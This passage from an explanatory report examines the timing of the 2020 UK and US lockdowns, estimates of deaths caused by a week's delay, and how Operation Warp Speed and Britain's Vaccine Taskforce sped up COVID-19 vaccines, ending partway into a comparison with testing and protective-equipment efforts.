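Opinion in government shifted towards stricter measures between 13 and 16 March. New data showed that Britain had several times as many cases as officials had thought, and that hospitals would be overwhelmed even if the spread were slowed. On 16 March Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published a projection of about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, and about 250,000 under the milder measures then being considered. The same day Johnson asked people to avoid pubs and unnecessary contact, and whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. Schools and pubs closed at the end of the week. Shopping streets were busy that weekend, and BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* includes a message saying that Londoners found the advice unclear or were ignoring it. On Monday 23 March Johnson announced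 the lockdown on television to 27 million people.

Ministers finally acted largely because of a forecast, since Britain had recorded only 55 deaths by 16 March. The forecast was probably much easier to believe than the warnings of 2019 because it concerned British hospitals over the following few weeks, and ministers had already watched hospitals in northern Italy fill up.

People still disagree about who was responsible. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* quotes Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, as saying the experts "advised us to do almost nothing". Hallett accepts that government scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, but she blames ministers for the failure to plan. None of the four governments had worked out how to impose or lift a lockdown.

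### The United States

The American government confirmed the country's first case on 21 January and barred most foreign travellers coming from China at the end of the month. On 7 February President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus was deadlier than flu, though he was playing it down in public. A faulty test hid most of the spread for weeks. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told reporters that Americans should expect severe disruption to their lives. Share prices fell, and the White House took control of what health officials said in public.

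Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March and three days later asked Americans to avoid gatherings of more than ten people. State governors held most of the power to close businesses and order people home. California's governor issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March.

### What a week costs

If infections double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five. If a government had taken the same steps a week earlier and people had responded in the same way, about a fifth as many infections and deaths would have followed.

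The result depends heavily on the doubling time, *d*. On 16 March SAGE thought British cases might be doubling every five or six days, in which case a week's delay would multiply them by about 2.4. A week later it estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days. Anyone who weighed the harm of a lockdown against the harm of waiting on 16 March was therefore counting perhaps half the actual harm of waiting.

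Deaths were an even worse guide, because they lag behind infections. If one infected person in a hundred dies, about three weeks after catching the virus, then Britain's 55 deaths by 16 March imply about 5,500 infections in late February. If infections doubled every three days, they would have reached about 700,000 by 16 March. This estimate is crude, but it is far higher than the roughly 1,500 cases Britain had confirmed by then. By 23 March, deaths had risen about sixfold, to 335.

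Models of other countries give similar results. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reviews a Chinese study which estimated that the epidemic would have reached 40,991 cases by the end of April 2020 with action five days earlier, and 351,874 with action five days later. Ten days of delay therefore multiplied cases by 8.6, equivalent to one doubling every 3.2 days. For Germany, Jonas Dehning and colleagues used an early spreading rate of 0.41 a day and a recovery rate of 0.12 a day in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, which implies that cases doubled about every two and a half days. In their model, moving the restrictions five days earlier or later changed the number of cases at least threefold.

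The best-known British estimate is smaller. The Inquiry found that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. It took this figure from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, by Knock, Whittles, Ferguson and colleagues (2021). They divided the people of each English region by age and stage of infection, treated care homes separately, and adjusted the model until it reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions and test results. When they reran the model with earlier restrictions, first-wave deaths fell from about 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range from 15,900 to 38,400.

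The simple formula gives a cut of 48 per cent only if the doubling time is more than seven days, so a three-day doubling time does not explain the result on its own. The Inquiry's executive summary described the scenario as a lockdown on or just after 16 March, but Ferguson has since confirmed to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which set out its concerns in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that the model also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Moving both should bring the cut closer to 80 per cent than moving the lockdown alone, which would have removed only a week of fairly slow growth if growth had already slowed after 16 March.

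Care homes probably explain some of the remaining gap. They accounted for a large share of first-wave deaths, and a lockdown of the general population did much less to stop the virus once it was inside them. The model also estimated growth region by region, and some regions may not have matched the three-day rule. Even at the favourable end of the range, deaths fall by about two-thirds. The formula is best read as an upper limit on what an earlier start could have achieved.

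The regulator also objected to the summary's use of the word "established", because modelling cannot establish how many people would have lived. Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, conceded this in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, but noted that the main report had used more careful language. He stood by the conclusion that the lockdown came a week too late, which Hallett had based on the evidence as a whole. She made no claim about the 227,000 deaths in the UK over the whole pandemic, since a smaller first wave would have changed the later course of the pandemic.

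Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University simulated the spread of COVID-19 in more than 3,000 US counties, using data on travel between them. They estimated how far transmission fell in each county from mid-March 2020, then reran the simulation with the same reductions starting earlier. In the version they released that May, they estimated that starting one week earlier would have avoided about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, or 55 per cent of the total, and that starting two weeks earlier would have avoided about 83 per cent.

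All these studies assume that people would have behaved the same way a week earlier. But some people stayed at home in late March because of that week's news, and an order on 9 March might have met more resistance. This makes the estimates somewhat too high, though nobody knows by how much.

### Places that acted early

Some governments moved much faster. The death figures are official counts to the end of 2020. Each country compiled its count somewhat differently, but the gaps between countries are far too large for counting methods to explain.

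| Place | Recent experience | Early action | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Deadly SARS outbreak in 2003 | Inspected flights from Wuhan from 31 December | 0.3 |
| South Korea | MERS outbreak in 2015, 38 deaths | Asked companies for tests in late January | 18 |
| New Zealand | Almost none | Announced a lockdown on 23 March, with 102 cases | 5 |
| United Kingdom | Almost none | Announced a lockdown on 23 March, with about 6,650 cases | 1,100 |
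| United States | Almost none | Declared a national emergency on 13 March | 1,050 |

Taiwan's officials began boarding planes from Wuhan to check passengers on the day the Wuhan notice appeared. After SARS, the government had set up an epidemic command centre with authority over other departments, and it activated the centre on 20 January, before Taiwan had a confirmed case. Within days it linked health insurance records to travel records so that doctors could see which patients had been in Wuhan. South Korea had learned from MERS how much damage a shortage of tests could do. Neither imposed a national lockdown in 2020.

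New Zealand had no such memory, and its pandemic plan, like Britain's, was for influenza. Its leaders changed course in March after seeing that China and others had driven infections down. Michael Baker, an epidemiologist who advised the government, has credited his belief that this was possible to the report of the WHO mission to China, which British officials could also read.

New Zealand and Britain announced their lockdowns on the same date, but New Zealand was early because it had so few infections. It could hope to eliminate the virus and then reopen schools and restaurants behind a closed border. Geography helped New Zealand, as it helped Taiwan, an island, and South Korea, whose only land border is closed. Britain is also an island, but it had far more travellers, and by late February many of them were bringing the virus home from Italy, Spain and France.

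The vaccines made early action much more valuable. Countries that had kept the virus out for a year could vaccinate most of their people before letting it in. Without a vaccine they would have had to stay closed indefinitely or accept many of the deaths they had avoided.

### Late again in the autumn

By September 2020 nobody in the British government could doubt the threat was real. Scientists understood the virus far better, and the country had many more tests. On 21 September SAGE recommended considering a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down before winter. In England the government banned gatherings of more than six people and later introduced a system of local tiers, which Hallett thought unlikely to work. Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about stricter measures. The second English lockdown began on 5 November. Hallett thinks a circuit breaker in late September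 or early October could have shortened it or perhaps made it unnecessary.

The Welsh government received advice to tighten restrictions on 5 October and began a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October. Between August and December, Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four UK nations. In Northern Ireland, where ministers split along party lines, restrictions lapsed for a week between two periods of closure, and cases rose by 25 per cent. Scotland's government quickly imposed strict local measures and got through the autumn without a national lockdown, so delay was not inevitable even within the UK.

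Then the Alpha variant, which spread more easily, appeared in Kent. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the arrival of such a variant as "entirely foreseeable". All four UK governments had planned to relax the rules for Christmas, and they did not change those plans until infections had reached a critical level. Schools closed again in January.

When vaccination began on 8 December 2020, about 62,000 people in the UK had died within 28 days of a positive test. Roughly as many again died over the next sixteen weeks, bringing the total to about 127,000 by the end of March 2021. Many of them were in groups only weeks away from a vaccine, so waiting was most wasteful just as vaccination, the fast part of the response, was starting to take effect.

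Ministers knew much more in the autumn than in February, but their incentives had hardly changed. A new restriction hurts businesses and families at once, while the infections it prevents would have shown up only weeks later. In August the government had even subsidised restaurant meals without consulting its scientific advisers. By the spring of 2021, England had been through three lockdowns. When the Delta variant arrived, all four UK governments did better, postponing their reopening to give more people time to get vaccinated.

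### Did lockdowns save lives?

Some critics think lockdowns did little, and so reject the premise that locking down sooner would have helped much. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke published the most cited version of this argument in 2022, as *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19 Mortality*. They selected 24 studies from more than 18,000 search results, choosing those that compared recorded deaths under stricter and looser rules and leaving out projections from epidemic models. They mainly estimated that lockdowns in Europe and the United States in the spring of 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 0.2 per cent. In a book the next year, they raised that estimate to 3.2 per cent.

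They were right to want evidence from outside the models, whose results often depend largely on their assumptions. But they counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, so a mask rule could qualify. Governments also tend to impose stricter rules where an outbreak is worse, and unless a study corrects for this, the rules will look ineffective. Their estimate measures what compulsion added to what people were already doing voluntarily. They also excluded studies of whether earlier lockdowns worked better than later ones, so their result is of little use for estimating the harm caused by a week's delay. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed a wider range of evidence in 2023 and concluded that social distancing and stay-at-home orders had substantially reduced transmission, and that such measures generally worked better when infections were low.

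Voluntary caution, as well as the law, contributed to the costs. Britain's economy shrank by about 10 per cent in 2020, and counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry spoke of harm to a generation's education and of untreated illness. In the United States, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare visits to businesses on either side of boundaries between places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 per cent, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. This weakens both the case that lockdowns wrecked the economy and the case that they stopped the virus.

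Sweden kept most schools and restaurants open, and its record partly supports each side. Its COVID-19 death rate in 2020 was about ten times Norway's, yet over the following two years it ended up with one of the lower excess death totals in Europe. Many Swedes live alone and the public largely followed advice, so other countries could not count on the same result.

Wood and Wit (2021) raised a more technical challenge to the 23,000 figure in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, which rebuilt the Imperial model. *R* is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an epidemic shrinks when *R* is below one. Knock and colleagues had found that only full lockdowns brought *R* below one, but they had allowed transmission to change direction only at chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements. When Wood and Wit let the data determine the timing, they found that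 *R* had probably fallen below one some days before the lockdown of 23 March. They concluded that the model was not a sound basis for estimating how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved, though they did not claim that lockdowns had no effect.

Hallett rejects the view that the March lockdown was a mistake. She argues that by then ministers had clear advice that the alternative was an unacceptable number of deaths, and that their own delay had left them no other options. But she also thinks that if the measures of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. Wood and Wit's result makes that more plausible, since it suggests that lighter measures and people's own caution were already reversing the epidemic's growth. It also undermines the model behind the estimate of 23,000 deaths. If Knock and colleagues are right instead, lighter measures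 alone would not have been enough, but starting them early would still have given Britain more time to expand testing and tracing. Either way, Britain would have been better off acting sooner, and the strongest critics of lockdowns have as much reason as anyone to regret the delay in February.

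## How did Operation Warp Speed help produce vaccines within a year?

A new vaccine normally takes about ten years, largely because companies study the results of each stage before deciding whether to pay for the next, more expensive one. Operation Warp Speed took over much of the financial risk so that companies could start the next stage early.

### From ten years to eleven months

Researchers first choose part of a virus to target, design a candidate vaccine, and test it in cells and animals. In phase 1 of the human trials, they give it to healthy volunteers, usually fewer than 100, mainly to check that it is safe. In phase 2, they study doses and immune responses in a somewhat larger group. In phase 3, they test whether the vaccine prevents disease, which can require tens of thousands of people. A regulator then reviews the evidence, and the company expands production.

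Moderna's vaccine went through all of this between 13 January and 18 December 2020. The usual times in the table are rough because development varies from vaccine to vaccine.

| Step | Usual time | Moderna in 2020 | Main reason for the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and animal tests | 3 to 6 years | 9 weeks | Earlier research |
| Phases 1 and 2 | 2 to 4 years | 19 weeks before phase 3 began | Overlapping trials |
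| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | 16 weeks to the first result | A large trial in a large epidemic |
| Regulatory review | About 1 year | 18 days | Early contact with the regulator, emergency rules |
| Large-scale production | Starts around approval | Started during the trials | Public money at risk |

Moderna's nine-week start was due to the earlier work on mRNA and the spike protein, not to Operation Warp Speed, which began in May. Companies also reused old safety data. One told the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that it did not need new animal studies because it already had more than ten on vaccines made in the same way, according to *Operation Warp Speed*. At least three of the programme's six companies started human trials before finishing some of their animal studies.

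Overlapping the human trials greatly reduced waiting. Officials at one company said they might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but took three weeks for COVID-19. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had begun it before completing phase 1. All six companies still collected safety and immune data from a small group before giving the vaccine to thousands of people.

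Phase 3 trials are hard to speed up because they can't end until enough volunteers have fallen ill. The COVID-19 trials were fast partly because governments had failed to contain the virus. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. By the final analysis 170 had caught COVID-19, of whom 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, so the vaccine had prevented about 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162). Those cases came quickly because the United States was recording more than 100,000 infections a day by early November. In Britain infections fell over the summer, and Oxford University's researchers relied partly on volunteers in Brazil and South Africa.

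Operation Warp Speed helped with phase 3 by preparing trial sites, supporting larger trials and working with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, so that companies measured success in the same way. The FDA gave companies feedback as they went along. Its staff once turned a letter into published guidance in two weeks, which usually takes a year, according to Arielle D'Souza, Kendall Hoyt, Christopher Snyder and Alec Stapp in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*.

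The FDA also used its power to authorize a product temporarily in an emergency. It had at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the trial participants, whereas a full licence typically requires six months of data. Most side effects appear within about six weeks, so the risk was fairly small, but even a very large trial can miss a harm that affects one person in several hundred thousand. American regulators learned only after the rollout that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine could cause a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder, and they later restricted its use.

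### Factories, suppliers and one command

A company normally waits for approval before it pays for large-scale production, since a failed vaccine would leave it with useless equipment. Under *at-risk manufacturing*, the government pays for production capacity during the trials. The public loses that money if the vaccine fails, but the first doses are ready as soon as a successful vaccine is approved. By January 2021, five of the six companies had started commercial-scale production.

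Funding alone could not fix shortages of materials. One plant waited between four and twelve weeks for items that used to arrive within a week. The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders before anyone else's. By December 2020, officials had used it to prioritize 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. They also sped up visas for foreign engineers and lent 16 military staff to two factories to check quality.

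Priority orders speed up delivery to one customer by delaying others. In December 2020 the drug company Horizon warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its treatment for a thyroid-related eye disease, because the contractor filling its vials had to put vaccines first.

Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the programme's science, and Gustave Perna, an army general, led its operations. They could make most decisions without asking permission, and could draw on several government departments. By the end of 2020, the government had committed roughly $13 billion, about $8.8 billion of it through "other transaction agreements", contracts that avoid many federal purchasing rules.

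Robert Kadlec, a health official who helped design the programme, told D'Souza and colleagues that he and his team had modelled it on the Manhattan Project, which built plants for three ways of enriching uranium before anyone knew which would work. Much of what D'Souza and colleagues report about leadership comes from journalists and participants, and is harder to check than trial dates or contracts. Still, a single command plausibly mattered. HHS had found in its 2019 exercise that it had no way to assign tasks to other departments, a problem Slaoui and Perna did not have.

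### Why back six vaccines?

Fewer than 7 per cent of vaccine candidates developed outside industry are licensed, so Slaoui's team chose several candidates that used three different technologies. It wanted candidates that could enter phase 3 trials between July and November 2020 and that factories could produce in hundreds of millions of doses by mid-2021.

| Companies | Technology | Position in January 2021 | Later outcome in the United States |
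|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | Authorized | Widely used |
| Moderna | mRNA | Authorized | Widely used |
| Johnson & Johnson | Harmless virus carrying the spike gene | Phase 3 | Authorized in February 2021, later restricted |
| AstraZeneca, with Oxford | Harmless virus carrying the spike gene | Phase 3 | Never authorized |
| Novavax | Spike protein with an immune stimulant | Phase 3 | Authorized in July 2022 |
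| Sanofi and GSK | Spike protein with an immune stimulant | Not yet in phase 3 | Never authorized |

D'Souza and colleagues explain the value of this variety with an example. Suppose a government can back four candidates and wants the best chance that at least one works. Susan Athey and other economists had estimated the odds for 20 leading candidates, and the four likeliest each had a 28.8 per cent chance. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

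1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴ = 74.3 per cent.

But three of those four used inactivated virus, an old method in which the manufacturer grows the virus and then kills it. If that method did not work against COVID-19, all three would fail. The economists' model allows for such shared failures and for the possibility that no vaccine works at all. It puts the chance of at least one success at 63.1 per cent. Replacing one of the three with the best mRNA candidate raises the figure to 65.8 per cent, even though that candidate had only a 21.6 per cent chance by itself.

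One forecast put the total harm of the pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. If a vaccine could prevent only a tenth of that, the swap's gain of 2.7 percentage points would be worth about $43 billion, more than the whole programme cost.

The same reasoning supports a larger portfolio, up to a point. The best six of the 20 candidates had a 74.5 per cent chance of producing at least one vaccine, and all 20 had an 87.3 per cent chance. In 2020 Athey and colleagues urged the government to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates, or at least $3.5 billion each. The twentieth candidate raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. If a vaccine prevents a tenth of the harm, that increase is worth about $3.2 billion, so the candidate would roughly break even. Whether the last few candidates are worth funding therefore depends on how much harm a vaccine would prevent, but the case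 for mixing technologies is strong on almost any assumption.

The example simplifies what Slaoui's team did. None of the team's six candidates used inactivated virus, because the team preferred methods that did not require growing a dangerous virus in bulk. The estimated odds also look too low in hindsight. If each candidate had about a one in five chance, six should have produced one or two successes, but the FDA authorized four. Of the other two, British regulators authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine, and European regulators eventually approved a later version of Sanofi and GSK's.

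This result may be explained by the fact that all six vaccines targeted the spike protein. They might all have failed together, but once one worked, the others probably would too. A vaccine could still fail. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, dropped both of its candidates in January 2021, and an mRNA vaccine from the German company CureVac was only about 48 per cent effective.

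### Paying for attempts and paying for success

A government can pay a company's costs as it develops a product, which economists call "push" funding, or promise a reward for the finished product, which they call "pull" funding. An advance purchase agreement is a form of pull funding in which the government agrees to buy a set number of doses at a set price, but pays only if the regulator authorizes the vaccine and the company delivers the doses.

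Push funding is much cheaper when some candidates are unlikely to succeed. D'Souza and colleagues imagine two companies that must each spend $1 billion to develop a vaccine and build capacity. One has a 50 per cent chance of success and the other has a 10 per cent chance. With push funding, the government pays both companies' costs, a total of $2 billion.

With pull funding, a company will take part only if the reward, multiplied by its chance of winning it, covers its costs. The likelier company needs a reward of $2 billion (0.5 × $2 billion = $1 billion), and the long shot needs $10 billion (0.1 × $10 billion = $1 billion). If the government offers everyone the same reward, it has to offer $10 billion. It can then expect to pay

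(0.5 + 0.1) × $10 billion = $6 billion.

The extra $4 billion all goes to the company more likely to succeed, which would have taken part for much less. If the government knew each company's odds, it could offer separate rewards of $2 billion and $10 billion, and its expected bill would fall back to $2 billion. But companies know their own odds better than officials do, and they have good reason to understate them.

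With push funding, companies may exaggerate their costs or take public money for projects they don't much believe in, and a research grant doesn't make them produce doses. Pull funding gives them a reason to finish, but it rewards speed only if the contract ties payment to delivery dates. If the price is the same this year or next, a company can save money by building a small factory and delivering slowly.

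Amrita Ahuja and colleagues, economists who studied vaccine contracts, recommended paying about 85 per cent of companies' costs directly and making the rest conditional on success. Operation Warp Speed also combined direct funding with payments that depended on success. All six companies had advance purchase agreements, and all except Pfizer also took money for development or production.

### Early vaccines, slow deliveries

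The programme met its January 2021 deadline for the first doses about two weeks early, but the 300 million doses it was aiming for came more slowly. By 31 January companies had released 63.7 million doses to the government, about 32 per cent of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna were contracted to supply by the end of March. D'Souza and colleagues write that each company owed 200 million, but the GAO's figure of 32 per cent makes sense only if that was the total for both.

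This was less of a failure than it looked, since vaccine production usually starts slowly and then speeds up. By the end of March, the government had distributed nearly 200 million doses, including some from Johnson & Johnson.

The programme had planned less thoroughly for vaccinating people than for producing the vaccines. Officials had spoken of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December, but only about three million had received a dose by then. The government shipped vaccines to the states, whose health departments were already overstretched and did not receive substantial federal money for the task until the end of December. By 31 January, Americans had received about 31 million injections, roughly half of the doses that companies had released.

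At-risk manufacturing also produced waste. Emergent BioSolutions was making the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines at the same Baltimore plant, and workers contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's with ingredients from AstraZeneca's. The mistake ruined material for up to 15 million doses, and regulators stopped production at the plant for months.

### What it cost and what the vaccines achieved

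Estimates of the programme's cost differ because they count different things. The GAO's $13 billion is what the government had legally committed by the end of 2020. The Congressional Research Service gave a budget of $18 billion. Kadlec and Paul Mango, another senior official, later put the total at $26 billion to $30 billion, though these are participants' figures and not an audit. In 2023, Hussain Lalani and colleagues found that the US government had spent at least $31.9 billion on mRNA vaccines alone. They counted grants and contracts from 1985 to 2022, so their total includes doses bought long after Operation Warp Speed had ended. Only $337 million of it was spent before the pandemic.

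Estimates of lives saved vary much more. Molly Steele and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that vaccination prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospital admissions in the United States in the first ten months. They used data on infections, vaccination and how well the vaccines worked to estimate how many vaccinated adults would have died without the vaccine. If a vaccine prevents 90 per cent of deaths, then for every vaccinated person who died, it saved about nine others. This method leaves out people who escaped infection because someone else had been vaccinated.

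Researchers working with the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, instead simulated the whole epidemic with and without vaccines, and estimated that vaccines had prevented 3.2 million American deaths by November 2022. Their estimate is much larger because it includes people protected indirectly and covers more than twice as long, including the Omicron wave. It also depends on how unvaccinated people would have behaved. Many would probably have stayed at home as deaths rose, so the true figure may well be lower.

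Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites a study estimating that vaccines had saved almost 450,000 people in England and over 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023, counting only those aged 25 or older. Relative to population, that is about eleven times Steele's figure for the United States. Much of the gap is due to the longer period covered by the British study, but a difference this large is a good reason not to rely on any single estimate.

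All these figures describe the vaccines' effects. Judging Operation Warp Speed requires estimating how much later the vaccines would have arrived without it.

### How much difference did the programme make?

Pfizer's vaccine is the best reason to doubt that Operation Warp Speed's research funding was necessary. The company turned down public money for development, paid for its own trials and factories, and reported its results on 9 November 2020, a week before Moderna. The United States would therefore probably have had a vaccine by December even if Slaoui's team had funded no research.

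Pfizer had some help from governments. BioNTech, which had designed the vaccine, received up to €375 million from Germany. The US government signed a contract in July 2020 to buy 100 million doses, so Pfizer had a buyer before phase 3 began. Pfizer still bore the financial risk that the vaccine would fail, but it was large enough to afford the loss.

Moderna could not have done the same, because it had never brought a product to market and had no large factories. Operation Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit for Moderna's vaccine, since BARDA, the federal office for emergency medicines, had agreed to fund the company's trials in April, a month before the program began. But Moderna supplied nearly half of the doses Americans received in the first months, and without public money for its factories and its largest trial, many of those doses would have come much later.

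So the programme probably did little to bring forward the first vaccine but greatly increased the supply of vaccines in early 2021. Ahuja and colleagues estimated that having the programme's production capacity three months earlier reduced the harm to the United States by $390 billion, or about $4.3 billion a day. At that rate, even a $30 billion programme would pay for itself if it sped up supply by a week.

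D'Souza and colleagues put the pandemic's forecast harm at an average of $26 billion a day and conclude that saving less than one day would cover the programme's budget. But a vaccine that arrives a day earlier does not prevent a whole day's harm, because most people still have to wait for their dose. A more realistic threshold is a week, and the programme almost certainly saved more than that.

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, which Patrick Vallance set up in spring 2020, worked on much the same principles as the American programme after a shaky start. A scientist who attended an early meeting told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that it risked becoming a "talking shop" until Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, and Clive Dix, a drug developer, joined. The Taskforce had a ring-fenced budget and its own procedure for getting ministers to approve spending, and the UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020)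 report called it inconceivable that the team could have secured its vaccines without them. It arranged access to seven vaccines, and Britain had used four of them by the time the Taskforce closed in September 2022, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*.

The British regulator also worked quickly, using a "rolling review" in which companies sent in data as they produced it instead of waiting until their trials ended. According to counsel in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *14 January 2025* (2025) transcript, experts commissioned by the inquiry found that this did not make the vaccines or the trials less safe. Britain, which had not paid for the development of Pfizer's vaccine, authorized it on 2 December, nine days before the United States did.

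Some of Britain's speed came from outside the Taskforce. Catherine Green, who runs Oxford's facility for making trial medicines, told the UK Parliament that her own team had made the first batch of the university's vaccine, which allowed the trial to begin in April 2020.

Britain had the same difficulty with production. In May 2020 ministers hoped to have 30 million doses of the Oxford vaccine by September. By November Bingham expected at most about four million by the end of the year, according to Research Professional News' *Vaccine taskforce chief now expects only up to four million doses*. The original target was based on yields rising steadily as production grew, but they did not.

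Britain had few factories of its own. Alexandra Jones, a senior civil servant, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that relying on foreign suppliers exposed the country to trade barriers and to governments keeping doses for themselves (*20 January 2025*, 2025). Dix described to the inquiry a failed attempt to have GSK make COVID-19 vaccines in Britain and a national manufacturing centre that came to nothing. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK emphasised much of this evidence in its *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025). The group represents people who lost relatives and wanted a critical verdict, but Dix had helped run the Taskforce and had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

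In the inquiry's *Module 4 Report* (2026), published that April, Hallett called the vaccines one of the success stories of the pandemic, a much kinder verdict than she had given on the lockdowns. She credited the Taskforce, the regulator and the government's willingness to fund vaccines that might fail, as well as decades of research and Britain's existing network for clinical trials. She did not try to estimate how much each had contributed. Keir Starmer told Parliament that the National Health Service had also helped, since it could offer a vaccine to the whole population (*Thursday 16th April 2026*, 2026). The inquiry also found that the scheme for compensating the small number of people harmed by the vaccines needs reform.

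Britain and the United States bought from many of the same companies, so they are not independent cases. The European Union is a useful comparison because it had access to the same vaccines but signed most of its contracts later and spent less on production. By the end of March 2021 its members had given about 17 doses per 100 people, compared with about 45 in the United States and more than 50 in Britain. Part of the gap arose because the EU exported many of the doses made there, while the United States exported almost none. Even so, the comparison suggests that national programmes did more to speed up vaccination than to speed up vaccine development.

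### Did the public get a fair deal?

Some critics accept that Operation Warp Speed was fast but think the government asked for too little in return. The flexible contracts made it easier to leave out terms that normally protect taxpayers. In November 2020, Sydney Lupkin of NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported that Pfizer's supply contract left out many of these terms, including rights over the vaccine's patents.

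Moderna is the more troubling example, because government scientists helped design its vaccine and public money paid for most of its development. When the company began selling doses commercially in 2023, it priced them at about $130 each, several times what the government had paid in 2020. But Moderna paid NIH $400 million to license the method of stabilizing the spike protein, so the public recovered some money through a patent it already held.

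Defenders of the programme can reply that weeks of haggling could have cost far more than a lower price would have saved. The United States at first paid at most about $40 for a full course, and by one estimate each course of early production capacity was worth $5,800 to the world.

That is a good answer to complaints about the price in 2020 but a weak one to complaints about later prices and ownership. A limit on prices after the emergency, or a right to license the vaccine to other manufacturers if supply ran short, would not have slowed production of the first doses. Tougher terms might have driven Pfizer away, since it could afford to refuse. But Moderna needed the money, so the government was in a strong position to ask it for more.

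### What could have been faster still?

The largest missed opportunity was probably production capacity. Ahuja and colleagues calculated that the ideal capacity for the United States was about twice what Operation Warp Speed installed. At that level, the benefit of building capacity three months early would have risen from $390 billion to $560 billion. Starting in February instead of May would also have helped, because companies could have stockpiled more doses by the day the FDA authorized their vaccines. But in February, few people in government thought the danger justified spending billions on factories for products that might not work.

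Governments could also have given more people a first dose sooner by delaying the second. Britain decided at the end of December 2020 to do this, with a delay of up to 12 weeks. The FDA refused to do the same. At least 92 per cent of volunteers in the American trials had received their second dose on schedule, so nobody knew how long one dose would protect people. The FDA was right about the evidence, but Britain's risky decision worked, and later studies found that a longer gap produced a stronger antibody response.

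Smaller doses might have allowed the same supply to vaccinate more people. One company told the GAO that it had not taken the time to find the lowest dose that worked and might be using more than it needed. Moderna later halved its dose for boosters. In simulations by Witold Więcek and colleagues, giving more people a fraction of a dose could have saved lives even if the smaller doses were considerably less effective.

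Human challenge trials were the most controversial proposal. Researchers would vaccinate volunteers, deliberately expose them to the virus and see who became ill. They could learn whether a vaccine worked from perhaps a hundred people in a few weeks, because they would not have to wait for people to catch the virus by chance. Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith argued for these trials in March 2020, and thousands of people volunteered. Opponents objected that doctors had no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill, and that results from healthy young adults might not apply to the elderly people who needed a vaccine most.

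A challenge trial would probably have saved only a modest amount of time. Scientists would first have needed to produce a suitable batch of virus and work out the dose. Regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people, and in the actual trials those data arrived shortly after proof that the vaccines worked. A challenge trial in the summer of 2020 might have helped officials decide which factories to expand, or whether to offer a vaccine early to people at very high risk. Researchers in London did not infect the first volunteers until March 2021. Vaccines were already in use by then, so the researchers aimed to study the disease.

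## Why were vaccines fast when testing, protective equipment and most treatments were not?

While companies developed vaccines in 2020, the British and American governments were trying to supply tests, protective equipment, treatments and replacement incomes. They had the same reasons to hurry and could spend almost without limit, yet several of these efforts went badly. Urgency and money therefore cannot fully explain why the vaccines came so quickly.

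| Effort | Start | First useful result | Scale reached | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US test | January 2020 | End of February 2020 | About 450 people tested by 26 February | A faulty kit, with no alternative |
| RADx, a US programme for new tests | April 2020 | A home test in December 2020 | Over 840 million tests by 2021 | New products and factories |
| UK protective equipment | Late March 2020 | A day's stock of every type in late May | 32 billion items ordered and 2.6 billion distributed by July | A worldwide shortage and poor data |
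| Antibody drugs | March 2020 | First US authorization in November 2020 | Millions of doses | New variants |
| RECOVERY, a UK drug trial | March 2020 | Dexamethasone result in June 2020 | Standard treatment worldwide | Most of the drugs it tested failed |
| CARES Act payments | March 2020 | Mid-April 2020 | About 160 million payments by the end of May | Missing bank details |
| Vaccines | January 2020 | December 2020 | Hundreds of millions of doses in 2021 | Production |

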